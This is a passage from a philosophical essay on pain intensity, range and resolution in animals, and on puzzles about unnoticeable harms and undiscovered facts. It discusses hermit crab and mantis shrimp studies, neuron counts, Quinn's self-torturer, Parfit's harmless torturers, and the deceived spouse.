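| Narrow | High | Many mild levels | Small changes to local circuits add levels without stronger signals |
| Wide | Low | A few levels, some of them extreme | A strong alarm needs no circuits for fine comparison |
| Wide | High | Many levels, some of them extreme | Any brain complex enough to feel may already support the whole scale |

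Humans have a wide range and high resolution, and Alonso and Schuck-Paim think ours is the only case we know with confidence. If early animals had a narrow range, and simple animals such as earthworms still do, these simple animals may never feel pain bad enough to be a serious concern. If early animals had a wide range, a very large number of animals could be capable of extreme suffering, whatever their resolution.

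Alonso and Schuck-Paim hoped that the biological requirements of each possibility would help narrow them down. More levels probably require more neurons, or more complicated connections between them, so that the animal can compare one level with another. Stronger pain probably requires more activity in the nervous system, which uses energy. In a later essay, they add that a small, ancient part of the brain may be enough to produce feelings, but that sustaining an intense feeling affects the whole body. Prolonged distress can interfere with feeding, reproduction and the immune system.

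The benefit of extreme pain might outweigh this disadvantage if the pain makes an animal drop everything else when its life is in danger. But the animal must be able to do something about the danger, and a short-lived animal with few possible responses would gain less. Finer resolution could sometimes have the same effect. An animal that is hungry and on fire needs the fire to feel worse than the hunger. A pain of 10 can outrank a hunger of 9 if the animal can tell them apart, so the pain doesn't have to be 100.

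The later essay also lists finer discrimination among the possible benefits of intense pain, because a wide scale leaves room for many degrees of harm. That would favour expansion only if adding levels within a narrow scale were difficult or required many resources. Nobody has measured what either change requires, so these arguments make all four combinations easier to understand but do little to rule any of them out. Alonso guesses that early animals had few levels of pain, all of them mild. He also doubts that a mouse and a monkey differ much in how intensely they can suffer.

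### Testing for range and resolution

Alonso and Schuck-Paim propose two kinds of test. One examines whether an animal responds in graded ways to different degrees of injury, and compares its responses with those of other species. The other measures how much energy the animal's nervous system spends on processing pain. They acknowledge that range and resolution are hard to separate in either test. A wider scale can also produce more varied behaviour, and finer discrimination also uses energy.

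Graded behaviour also need not reflect graded feeling. A thermostat that heats harder in a colder room, for example, has graded responses. Better evidence would come from animals that weigh pain against something else. Alonso and Schuck-Paim mention a 2009 experiment by Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, in which hermit crabs that received electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a shell they liked than one they liked less. A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell.

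An experimenter could extend this method by testing many strengths of shock and many kinds of shell. If a slightly stronger shock makes a crab accept a slightly worse shell, the crab's evaluative discrimination is fine-grained, as well as its sensory discrimination. This would be good evidence of resolution, but it would not reveal the crab's range, because a crab that felt both the shocks and the comfort of the shell ten times as intensely could make exactly the same choices.

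A reader raised a similar difficulty, asking Alonso and Schuck-Paim what it would mean to call one pain 13 times as intense as another. The reader suggested a definition from the theory of choice under risk, in which pain A is 13 times as bad as pain B if a rational being would be indifferent between suffering B for certain and taking a 1 in 13 chance of A. This gives ratios between one animal's pains, but comparing a fly's pain with a human's also requires a common unit. Among humans, the unit might be a stubbed toe, if we assume that it hurts most people about equally, but it is hard to think of an experience that would work for both humans and flies.

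Alonso agreed that nobody can yet estimate such ratios across species, but he expects this to become possible. He thinks a pain rated −2.456, for example, could one day mean the same amount of suffering in a human, a fish and a fly. This may be right if intensity corresponds to some physical feature that all three share, but researchers would have to identify that feature without verbal reports of pain from the fish or the fly.

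### What counts as resolution

Other readers pressed Alonso and Schuck-Paim to clarify what they meant by resolution. In February 2026 they revised their discussion to mention Shevlin's distinction and to align resolution with "evaluative acuity", a term from a 2020 paper on animal consciousness by Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton. The revised definition of resolution is the number of gradations available to an animal, "or equivalently" the smallest difference in intensity it can notice.

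Resolution can be measured by the number of gradations or by the smallest noticeable difference, and these measures are equivalent only for animals with the same range. An animal with a scale from 0 to 10 in 10 steps has as many gradations as one with a scale from 0 to 100 in 10 steps, but it can notice a difference a tenth of the size. Its resolution is therefore the same by the first measure and ten times as high by the second.

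One of these readers suggested defining resolution as the number of levels divided by the distance they cover. Alonso rejected this because it requires meaningful distances between levels of pain in different species, and he thinks researchers can currently judge only whether one species' worst pain is higher or lower than another's. He also denied that resolution is simply the number of levels, and described it as the fineness of an animal's internal discrimination. But if there are no distances to measure, it is unclear what "fineness" could mean other than the number of levels. Counting levels requires no common unit between species, but for that reason the count doesn't measure how bad the worst level is.

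Birch, Schnell and Clayton's term has a slightly different meaning. They separate perceptual richness (how much detail an animal consciously perceives) from evaluative richness, which concerns the feelings that guide its decisions. Evaluative richness includes bandwidth (how many considerations the animal takes into account at once) and acuity (how sensitive its decisions are to small differences in those considerations). If a rat weighed hunger, cold and the smell of a cat when choosing where to feed, that would be a sign of bandwidth. If a slightly stronger smell changed its choice, that would be a sign of acuity.

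Neither part directly measures intensity. A rat could weigh a dozen considerations very precisely and feel only mild unease about the cat.

Perceptual richness is even less closely tied to welfare. Birch and his colleagues assess it separately for each sense, because an animal may perceive smells in great detail but see poorly. A dog that distinguishes thousands of smells has a rich sense of smell, but it may be indifferent to most of them, just as some patients could tell a pinprick from a touch without minding either.

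### The eyes of the mantis shrimp

Counting an animal's receptors is an unreliable way to estimate how finely it perceives, as mantis shrimp show. Some species of these crustaceans have 12 types of colour receptor, whereas most people have three. Together, the 12 types cover wavelengths from about 300 to 720 nanometres, from deep ultraviolet to far red. Biologists might reasonably have expected the animals to distinguish colours very precisely.

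In 2014, Hanne Thoen and colleagues trained mantis shrimp to choose light of a particular wavelength for food, then offered that light alongside another. The shrimp could distinguish wavelengths that were far apart but began to fail when the difference was between 25 and 12 nanometres. Humans can distinguish many colours that are only a few nanometres apart.

As a rough illustration, steps of 20 nanometres would divide the mantis shrimp's visible range of 420 nanometres into 21 parts, while steps of 3 nanometres would divide the human range, from about 400 to 700 nanometres, into 100. Real thresholds vary with wavelength, but on these figures the mantis shrimp has about a fifth as many noticeable steps as humans, despite having four times as many receptor types.

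The likely reason is that the two species use their receptors differently. The human visual system compares the signals from its three receptor types, so a small change in wavelength alters the balance between them. Thoen and colleagues suggest that a mantis shrimp scans an object and recognises its colour from the pattern of receptors that respond, without comparing their signals so finely. This may identify colours quickly, but it misses small differences between them.

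Receptor counts are weak evidence even of sensory discrimination, because what an animal can distinguish also depends on how its nervous system combines the signals. To infer welfare from receptors, we would also have to show that the animal is conscious of the colours it distinguishes, that it prefers some of them to others, and that those preferences are strong enough to matter.

### Faint feelings and overwhelming ones

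Some people think simple animals have only faint feelings. The animal advocate Matt Ball, whom Schukraft quotes, writes that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft objects that feelings evolved to motivate animals, and that a barely perceptible pain would motivate them badly. An insect that hardly minded injury would be at a disadvantage compared with one that minded it a lot.

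A defender of Ball's view can reply that only relative strength matters. If a fly's hunger has an intensity of 0.01 and its injury 0.02, the injury still takes priority. Schukraft answers that we would think something had gone wrong with a person who went to extreme lengths to avoid a very mild pain. Anyone who thinks this is normal in insects therefore needs to explain how evolution separated motivation from intensity.

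The connection between the intensity of a feeling and the effort it produces may hold within a species without holding between species. A person runs faster from a worse pain because the human nervous system links intensity to effort. A fly's nervous system could link the same effort to a much weaker feeling. Schukraft's argument gives some reason to doubt that insects' feelings are all extremely faint, but little evidence of how intense they are.

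Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has explored the opposite possibility. If the intensity of pain depends on the proportion of an animal's pain neurons that are active, then a few active neurons in a tiny brain "could feel like the worst thing in the world". In the extreme case, a creature would have only two states, no pain and the worst pain possible. It would have the lowest possible resolution, but its range might equal or exceed a human's.

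Rethink Priorities' review finds little evidence that pain intensity depends on the share of pain neurons active at once, or that this share is larger in small brains. Alonso and Schuck-Paim add that Tomasik's suggestion implies that animals with simpler brains suffer more. They think this ignores physical limits on what a small nervous system can produce. A creature with only two states would also make poor decisions. If a thorn already caused it the worst possible pain, it would have no reason to avoid a fire while escaping the thorn.

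The example still shows one way low resolution could be bad for an animal. Suppose injuries vary evenly in severity from 0 to 10. An animal with fine resolution feels each injury in proportion, so its average pain is 5. A second animal has the same range but only two levels, and it feels a pain of 10 whenever an injury's severity exceeds some threshold.

| Severity at which the two-level animal feels pain | Its average pain | Average pain of the finer animal |
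|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Above 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Above 9 | 1 | 5 |

If ignoring a real danger does much more harm than a false alarm, evolution may favour a low threshold, and the two-level animal will then feel pain even at minor threats and suffer more than the finer one. But some biologists expect short-lived animals to have less use for detailed information about harm, because they have less time to learn from it. Such an animal might have a high threshold and feel pain only when it was close to death. The finer animal does not have a larger range in either case, so the difference in suffering does not come from a greater potential for satisfaction.

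Schukraft found that conceptual discrimination could also make pain either worse or milder. An animal that distinguishes the present from the future may take comfort in knowing that a pain will soon end, but it may also dread the next one. A person who understands why a nurse is giving her an injection may mind it less than a dog would, but an injury that she considers unjust may hurt her more. Animals that learn slowly may also have evolved to feel stronger pain because it helps them learn.

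Because these effects conflict, Schukraft doesn't treat general intelligence as a good guide to intensity. He thinks humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar intensity ranges, since the brain regions that produce basic emotions are evolutionarily old and similar across mammals. He is much less certain about other animals.

### Counting neurons

Several writers have proposed using the number of neurons in an animal's nervous system as a rough guide to how much its welfare should count. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, gives the average human about 86 billion neurons and the average chicken about 220 million. If welfare increased in proportion to neuron count, improving one person's life would count as much as similarly improving the lives of about 390 chickens.

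Neuron counts are more plausible as evidence of resolution than of range. A single neuron's signal is noisy, and averaging several signals makes small differences easier to detect. If each neuron's noise is independent, averaging n neurons reduces the noise by a factor of √n. In this simple case, an animal with 390 times as many neurons could distinguish about 20 times as many levels. It might distinguish more if different neurons specialised in different parts of the scale.

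This applies only to neurons that help to represent the feeling. Shriver points out that large animals need many neurons just to sense and move their bodies, and elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. What a brain can process also depends on how its neurons connect, how fast they fire and how far apart they are. Some invertebrate neurons don't rely on the all-or-nothing signals typical of vertebrates, so one neuron in a crab and one in a cow may not do comparable work. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has very few neurons but a very fine sense of temperature, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring even sensory resolution from a neuron count.

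Using neuron counts as evidence of range requires showing that more neurons make feelings more intense. Studies of people don't consistently support this. Shriver cites research in which people who were more sensitive to heat and cold pain had a thicker cortex in a region that processes touch. But chronic pain often goes with a loss of volume in regions that researchers associate with pain, which would be surprising if more neurons meant more intense pain.

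More brain activity doesn't simply mean more pain, either. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues used machine learning to find a pattern in brain scans that identified acute physical pain with over 90% accuracy. The pattern included decreases in activity in some areas as well as increases in others. Shriver concludes that what neurons do matters more than how many of them are active. But brains differ much less between people than between species, so these studies can't rule out a connection between neuron counts and range across the animal kingdom.

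Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* recommends combining neuron counts with other evidence instead of using them alone or ignoring them. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but a count that mainly reflects resolution would still bias the combined result if researchers treated it as a measure of range.

### Estimating range from many traits

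Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate welfare ranges for 11 farmed species. It assumes hedonism and defines an animal's welfare range as the difference between its best and worst possible states. Because there is no agreed way to measure how intensely animals feel, the researchers looked for over 100 indirect signs, such as whether an animal can stop responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. They combined the results in several models, then adjusted them for the chance that a species feels nothing and for the possibility that time may seem to pass faster for some animals than for others.

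The table gives some of the estimates, with the human range set at 1.

| Species | Middle estimate | Spread (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | from 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | from 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | from 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | from 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | from 0 to 1.149 |

The middle estimate of a chicken's welfare range is about 130 times the value expected from its neuron count. The estimates are so uncertain that a shrimp's welfare range could be zero or larger than a human's. The researchers find it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, as the estimates imply, but they had no principled way to correct the result. They call the figures placeholders until better research is available.

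Many of the signs the researchers used concern how complex an animal's decisions are, how richly it represents the world or how varied its emotions are. Most of these seem closer to resolution or bandwidth than to range. A bee that solves difficult problems may have many levels of feeling, but inferring that its worst level is especially bad requires something like Shevlin's expansion account. The researchers reply that each sign is relevant to intensity under at least one theory of what feelings are for, and that they had no independent way to check which signs to reject.

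They also built a model based on just-noticeable differences, but left it out of the estimates because it required assumptions that the rest of the project didn't. For such a model to measure range, a noticeable step would have to be worth about the same in a bee as in a pig. Edgeworth assumed this about people, and there is even less evidence for it across species.

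## Pain increased too slowly to notice

Nobody knows whether a bee's smallest step of pain is as large as a pig's. Small steps are a problem even within one person, because pain can build up through changes too small to notice. According to step 1 of the argument, a being can prefer one state to another only if it can tell them apart. If welfare depends on satisfied preferences, it seems to follow that a difference nobody can detect is neither good nor bad for anyone. The example of sugar in coffee already made this doubtful, and the doubt is more serious when a series of such differences ends in agony.

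### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a series in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. In the terms White (2015) quotes in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, the device's dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the man can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. Each week he may try out different settings, and then the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there, or move it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never move it down.

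At setting 1,000 the man has $10 million, and he would give it all back to be rid of the pain. White points out that the pain needn't be especially intense at any one moment to ruin his life, because it will never stop.

Setting 1 feels the same to the man as setting 0 and comes with an extra $10,000, so he prefers it. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on:

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, …, 1,000 ≻ 999.

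If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer 1,000 to 0. He prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a circle. The coffee drinker was indifferent between neighbouring cups, which a semiorder allows. But the money makes this man prefer each setting to the one before it, and no semiorder allows the circle that results.

Tenenbaum and Raffman add in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that such a person would pay extra to return to the start. If he could do this repeatedly, he would get poorer with each cycle, although he had preferred every move he made.

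None of this makes step 1 false. The man can tell $10,000 from nothing, and he has no preference between settings 500 and 501 based on the pain alone. The question is whether the move to 501 can still be bad for him.

### The harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, spread the steps among many people. In his "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but each torturer can now say that nobody would have noticed a difference if he had not taken part.

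This excuse fails if every turn adds a thousandth of a victim's pain, because each torturer then adds a thousandth to each of a thousand victims, which is as much pain in total as he used to inflict on one. But this calculation assumes that an increase too small to notice is still an increase in pain.

Parfit used a case about relieving pain to show how hard it is to deny that pain can change unnoticeably. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, for a thousand men with painful thirst to share equally. Suppose that once the men have a tenth of a pint each, they can't notice another thousandth of a pint. If pain can't lessen unnoticeably, their thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on. If "at least as bad as" is transitive, a full pint each relieves their thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, which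 is absurd.

Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to accept at least one of these claims:

- An unnoticeable step can make a person worse off.
- At least one of the steps is noticeable after all.
- A series of steps can ruin a person's life although none of them makes it worse.

### Pain that gets worse unnoticed

Parfit accepted that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. He thought a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop. People make small mistakes when they report other experiences, and he saw no reason why they wouldn't also make them about pain.

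This answer fits a preference-based view of welfare quite well. The man may have a slightly stronger desire for the current to stop at setting 501 than at 500, yet be unable to say which setting he would rather have. Step 1 is then true, because he has no preference between the two settings. He is still worse off at 501, because the current frustrates a stronger desire.

A hedonist has more difficulty, since it sounds odd to say that one pain feels worse than another to someone who can't feel the difference. *Quality Precision* (Ben, 2025), an essay on the website LessWrong, gives an example that helps somewhat. Ben describes trying to read from a screen, noticing blurred vision, and only then realising that a painful migraine had been going on for over an hour. In hindsight, skipping afternoon tea and repeatedly adjusting the screen's brightness looked like responses to the pain. But Ben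 could have noticed the migraine sooner by attending to it, whereas the self-torturer can't feel the difference between 500 and 501 however hard he concentrates.

If unnoticeable steps can make him worse off, he has an ordinary reason to stop. Suppose that each $10,000 is worth 0.1 units of welfare to him and that the pain at setting n costs him 0.0003n² units. His welfare is then

W(n) = 0.1n − 0.0003n².

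His net gain rises to about 8.3 at setting 167 and then falls, reaching −200 at setting 1,000. Moving from 167 to 168 gives him 0.1 units of benefit from the money but adds 0.1005 units of pain. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of *Paradox Lost*, defends a solution of this kind, in which an undetectable harm can outweigh a detectable benefit.

Tenenbaum and Raffman would disagree about the move to 168, because they hold that the man, if offered a single choice between two neighbouring settings, could always reasonably take the higher one and the money. White agrees, and thinks anyone who denies this is denying that there is a puzzle.

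But this is hard to reconcile with treating welfare as something that adds up. In the example, the man loses 300 units of welfare to pain over the 1,000 steps and gains 100 from the money, so the average step does three times as much harm as good. At least some steps must therefore leave him worse off, even if he can't feel which.

### Whether some step must be noticeable

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that a series of unnoticeable steps can't lead from comfort to agony. He is defending consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, and he finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse without seeming worse.

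In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a single victim's machine. With every switch off, the victim answers "no" to the question "Are you in pain?" If no single switch makes a perceptible difference, the victim must also answer "no" with one switch on, with two on, and so on up to all thousand. But with all thousand on, the victim says "yes". The answer must therefore change at some point, and Kagan concludes that at least two neighbouring states are perceptibly different.

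The change could be slight. The victim might hesitate before saying "no", or report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's puzzle also rests on a mistake. As Tenenbaum and Raffman explain their solution, the man tries the settings in various orders, describes each one in words such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful", and then learns how often he used each description for each setting. Because the top and bottom of the dial feel so different, the frequencies must differ between at least one pair of neighbouring settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. He should treat this difference as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, and stop when the expected pain outweighs the money.

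Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man may care only about how he feels now, and that what he would say at other times doesn't create a felt difference now. This reply is less convincing when the device stays on for life. If the frequencies reflect how often the pain is moderate, the extra 0.3 percentage points amount to about 26 hours of moderate pain a year. The reply is much stronger if the frequencies reflect only his choice of words.

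Vagueness is central to the dispute between Kagan and Julia Nefsky, who published a reply to him in 2011. Someone sorting paint samples from blue to green has to stop saying "blue" somewhere, even if no two neighbouring samples look different. Likewise, a victim near the border of pain might switch from "no" to "yes" when asked about pain, without feeling any change. Kagan answers that the victim's reports are spontaneous descriptions of experience, so if the reports differ, the experience does too. But he also allows that a victim may give different answers in the same state. One change of answer is therefore very weak evidence that the experience has changed, and only a lasting change in how often the victim says "yes" would be good evidence.

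Kagan will let others call the differences imperceptible, as long as they agree that these are differences in how the victim feels. This brings his view very close to Parfit's.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post replying to Nefsky, argues that it hardly matters whether the harm comes in many tiny steps or a few larger ones. Suppose the thousand switches together cause 100 units of pain. If the pain rises evenly, each switch adds 0.1 units. If it rises in 20 jumps of 5 units, each switch has a 2% chance of causing a jump, so its expected harm is still 0.1 units.

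This appeal to expected value works only for someone who doesn't know where the jumps are. Kagan accepts that if someone knows an act will make no difference, its expected harm is zero. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Nefsky has since questioned such appeals, partly because people may have reason to be confident that they are far from the point where anything changes.

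### Choosing a whole series

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that if the self-torturer goes all the way to 1,000, his series of choices is irrational even though no single choice is. As White explains their view, the man wants a relatively pain-free life, and it is vague what counts as one. Writing a good book is similar. An author must write on many days, but she need not write on any particular day. The man must likewise stop somewhere, but he need not refuse any particular step.

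This also explains why he may stop early. Nobody could finish a book without sometimes turning down an evening out that seemed more attractive than another few pages. If it is ever rational to pursue a vague aim, it must sometimes be rational to pass up what looks best at the moment.

Several philosophers doubt that vagueness is the right explanation. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, since less pain is better and there is no vague level at which we have avoided enough. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case against the standard theory of choice fails if the puzzle is just another version of the paradox of the heap, the problem of how many grains of sand make a heap.

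White thinks their account is incomplete. A more common answer is that the man should plan where to stop and keep to his plan. White allows that this may be reasonable advice but argues that it doesn't explain why going all the way is irrational. A man who reaches 1,000 without ever making a plan hasn't broken one, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White would judge his choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the start. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that every advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that some advances fail a further requirement.

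These are theories of rational choice, and they can specify when the man should stop without settling whether the move from 500 to 501 is bad for him. But someone who wants to tie welfare closely to discrimination can draw a reply from them. The man can easily tell a life at setting 150 from a life at setting 1,000, and he prefers the first. If only preferences about large parts of a life count toward welfare, as Parfit proposed in response to his addict example, the series of increases can ruin the man's life even if no single step makes it worse.

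It is then difficult to explain what made his life worse. Parfit suggested that even if no torturer harms anyone, each acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why a torturer whose turn of the dial makes no difference should count as part of the group that does the harm. The man's thousand steps raise the same problem. If none of them lowers his welfare, it is hard to see how they lower it together.

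Parfit's example of a single torturer tests whether one step matters by itself. Only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims already have natural pains about as bad as 500 turns of the switch would cause. He turns each switch once. Parfit was inclined to think this is wrong, but knew many people who disagreed. If unnoticeable steps can add to pain, the single torturer adds as much pain in total as he would have if the other 999 had come too.

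### Using a third setting

In practice, the man may be able to tell neighbouring settings apart by indirect discrimination, which means comparing each with a third. Kagan suggests that a victim who notices no difference between states 66 and 67 might find that 67 feels different from state 0 while 66 does not.

Suppose the self-torturer notices a difference only between settings at least 30 apart. He can't tell 66 from 67 directly. But he can tell 67 from 37 and not 66 from 37, so 66 and 67 must be different. He can distinguish any two neighbouring settings on the dial this way, by comparing both with a suitable third.

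The longest series in which he can tell each setting from the one before by direct comparison has 34 settings (0, 30, 60, and so on up to 990). He can distinguish all 1,001 settings by indirect comparison. The arithmetic of step 3 therefore gives him 561 pairs of levels to rank if we count by direct comparison and 500,500 if we count by indirect comparison, although his pain is the same either way.

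Indirect discrimination shows that the settings differ, but it doesn't prove that they feel different. The philosopher Ned Block gives the example of two guitar strings with very slightly different pitches. They may sound the same when played separately, but together they produce beats, a pulsing in loudness. If the strings vibrate 440 and 441 times a second, a listener hears one beat a second. The listener can tell from the beats that the pitches differ, even though they may have exactly the same experience of each string alone.

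Block thinks special clues such as beats tend to disappear when the situation changes, so a difference that shows up in many kinds of comparison is more likely to lie in the experiences themselves. The self-torturer has no obvious equivalent of beats, since he goes only by how each setting feels, so indirect discrimination would be fairly good evidence that settings 66 and 67 feel different. Block also allows that two conscious experiences can differ in a way the person cannot notice.

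One possible explanation of such a difference is that pains are imprecise. Lee, in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, points out that an object seen from the corner of the eye may look red without looking any particular shade of red. He therefore represents an experience as a region on a scale rather than a point. If the pain at setting 500 covered the region from 45 to 55, the pain at 501 might cover the region from 45.05 to 55.05. The two pains would differ, but they would overlap so much that anyone might fail to tell them apart.

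### Detection as a probability

The sharp limit of 30 settings was a simplification, because people get gradually better at telling two settings apart as the gap between them grows. Someone who picks the more painful of two settings 51% of the time is responding to a real difference, but showing this takes a very long test.

In a test of n trials, the proportion that a guesser gets right varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Suppose an experimenter accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for someone who can tell the settings apart, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real ability. The person's advantage over guessing, d, must then be about 2.5 standard deviations, so the number of trials is roughly

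n ≈ (1.25/d)².

The test needs 25 trials for someone who is right 75% of the time (d = 0.25), but about 15,600 for someone who is right 51% of the time (d = 0.01).

The table applies this to the self-torturer. It assumes that he can pick the more painful of two neighbouring settings 51% of the time, that every setting adds the same amount of felt pain, and that his judgement varies at random as in Thurstone's model.

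| Success rate that counts as telling settings apart | Gap required | Steps between 0 and 1,000 | Trials needed to reveal one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 setting | 1,000 | about 15,600 |
| 60% | 10 settings | about 100 | about 160 |
| 75% | 27 settings | 37 | about 25 |

Quinn's weekly trial period would be too short for the hardest of these tests. At one comparison a minute, 15,600 trials take 260 hours, and a week has 168. The frequencies in Tenenbaum and Raffman's example would take even longer to establish, because by the same standards the man would have to describe each setting about 50,000 times to show that he calls one "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the other 4%. Thousands of shocks might also change how much he feels. Kagan notes that a constant current may hurt more the longer it runs.

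A large group can reveal the difference much faster. If a million people with the same sensitivity each compared the two settings once, about 510,000 would pick the more painful one. Guessing would almost never produce a majority that large. The experimenter would have excellent evidence that one setting tends to feel worse, even though no single person had shown any ability to tell the two apart.

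The number of discriminations the self-torturer can make depends on whether he may use a third setting, how many trials he gets and what success rate the experimenter requires. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that his welfare depends on that number. On that view, if the required success rate is 75%, moving the dial up by 26 settings would do him no harm, but moving it up by 27 would. Psychologists use the 75% threshold because it is a convenient convention, and it would be strange if the badness of his pain depended on it.

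A defender of step 1 could avoid choosing a threshold by saying that the man can tell two settings apart if some number of trials, however large, would reveal a difference. Every setting on the dial might then count, and the small increases could add up to agony. But step 1 would then rule out very little, only differences that would never affect his judgements. Discrimination would also be a poor measure of what he has at stake, since a difference that takes 15,600 trials to detect can be one of a thousand that together ruin his life.

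## The deceived spouse and the forged painting: facts a person never discovers

With enough trials, the self-torturer could detect even the smallest increase in his pain. But some facts about a person's life make no difference to their experience, so no number of trials would reveal them. Suppose Clara and Ruth have lives that feel exactly the same. Each wants her husband to love her, and each is sure that he does. Clara is right, but Ruth's husband pretends for thirty years, and she dies without suspecting anything.

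Similarly, an art lover might want to own a Vermeer but have a copy so exact that he couldn't tell the two apart side by side. He enjoys it as much as he would enjoy the original.

Ruth and the owner can tell the two possibilities apart in thought, but they can't tell which one is real. It is still hard to deny that they prefer one to the other. Ruth would hire a detective if she had any suspicion, and the owner paid far more than he would have paid for a copy. So step 1, that preference requires discrimination, is plausible here only if discrimination in thought is enough. That leaves open whether a frustrated preference makes someone's life worse if they never find out.

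### Lives that feel the same

In *The limits of well-being*, Kagan (1992) sorts theories by the kinds of fact that can make a person well off. Some include only pleasure and the absence of pain, some add other mental states, and some also include facts outside the mind. Only theories that include outside facts can count Ruth as worse off than Clara. Both women would score the same on a survey of life satisfaction, since, as *The Elements of Well-Being* notes, people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about almost everything in them.

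The best-known argument for including outside facts is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. A person floats in a tank while the machine gives them whatever experiences they want and makes them seem real. If only experiences mattered, it would seem foolish not to plug in for life, yet many people say they would refuse. Sumner thinks this reluctance is hard to interpret, because people may worry about power failures or sadistic operators even when the example rules them out. He also thinks it would be puritanical to insist that an evening of illusion is always worse than one of reality.

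*Deceived Businessman* (Weijers, 2017) presents Kagan's case of two successful businessmen who had identical experiences, though one of them was deceived about a lot in his life. The case avoids the problem of risk because nobody has to choose anything, and both men are dead, so nothing can go wrong later. Anyone who thinks the deceived man had a worse life must therefore think that deception can be bad for someone in itself, apart from any effect on how he feels.

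Intuitions about this case are still imperfect evidence. In ordinary life, deception usually has effects even if nobody discovers it. A husband who is only pretending might be less patient when his wife is ill, and she would have a worse week without knowing why. People who pity the businessman may be thinking of deceptions like that one, although the example excludes them.

Another possible answer is that the businessman was well off but his life went badly. Kagan's *Me and My Life* centers on this distinction and argues that attempts to define well-being have confused the two ideas. Ruth herself might then have lost nothing, even though her life contained a failed marriage. Sumner considers a related suggestion, that a life full of illusion can go well for the person living it and yet be unworthy of a human being. He finds this hard to accept, because people who discover a deception are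 hurt and angry, which suggests that they cared about how things really were. Ruth cared about this too, although she never discovers the deception.

### The experience requirement

The philosopher James Griffin would prefer other people's real reactions, however bitter, to affection from perfect actors. Sumner quotes Griffin's explanation that this "would make for a better life for me to live." Sumner agrees that welfare can't consist only of mental states. But he defends an experience requirement, under which nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience, directly or indirectly.

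It isn't obvious how he can hold both views. If Ruth's life can be worse than Clara's only by feeling different, the deception doesn't harm her. Sumner finds a possible solution in John Stuart Mill, who seemed to think of a pleasure as the enjoyment of something in the world. On that view, Clara enjoys her husband's love, while Ruth enjoys something she mistakes for love. Each woman's marriage is part of her experience, so a loose version of the requirement might allow their welfare to differ. Sumner says he doesn't have a definitive account.

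*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) also quotes Griffin as saying that he would be worse off if someone cheated him out of an inheritance he had never expected, even if he never found out. This case is easier to reconcile with the experience requirement than Ruth's. With the money he might have had a warmer house and longer holidays, so his experiences would have been different, and even a hedonist can say that the fraud was bad for him. The only reason he can't detect the loss is that he never gets to compare the two lives.

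### Parfit's stranger

If undiscovered facts can affect a person's welfare whenever that person has a preference about them, a great many facts will affect it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger was later cured. If satisfying any desire is good for the person who has it, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

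Heathwood quotes a more extreme example from Kagan, in which a man who loves prime numbers hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, a theory that counts every desire implies that his life is better for it.

Parfit can distinguish the stranger's recovery from the stranger's death as clearly as Ruth can distinguish love from pretence. Both have a strong preference, and neither knows the outcome. Yet many people who think Ruth's life went worse than she believed don't think the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit. If they are right, discrimination and preference together aren't enough for an outcome to affect a person's welfare.

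*Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* divides desire theories into unrestricted ones, which count all of a person's desires, and restricted ones, which count only some. Parfit describes a restricted version called the Success Theory, which counts only preferences about one's own life. It counts Ruth's preference but not Parfit's preference about the stranger. Parfit contrasts this theory with Preference-Hedonism, which counts only preferences about features of one's life that one can detect by introspection. On that view, it's enough that Ruth believes her husband loves her.

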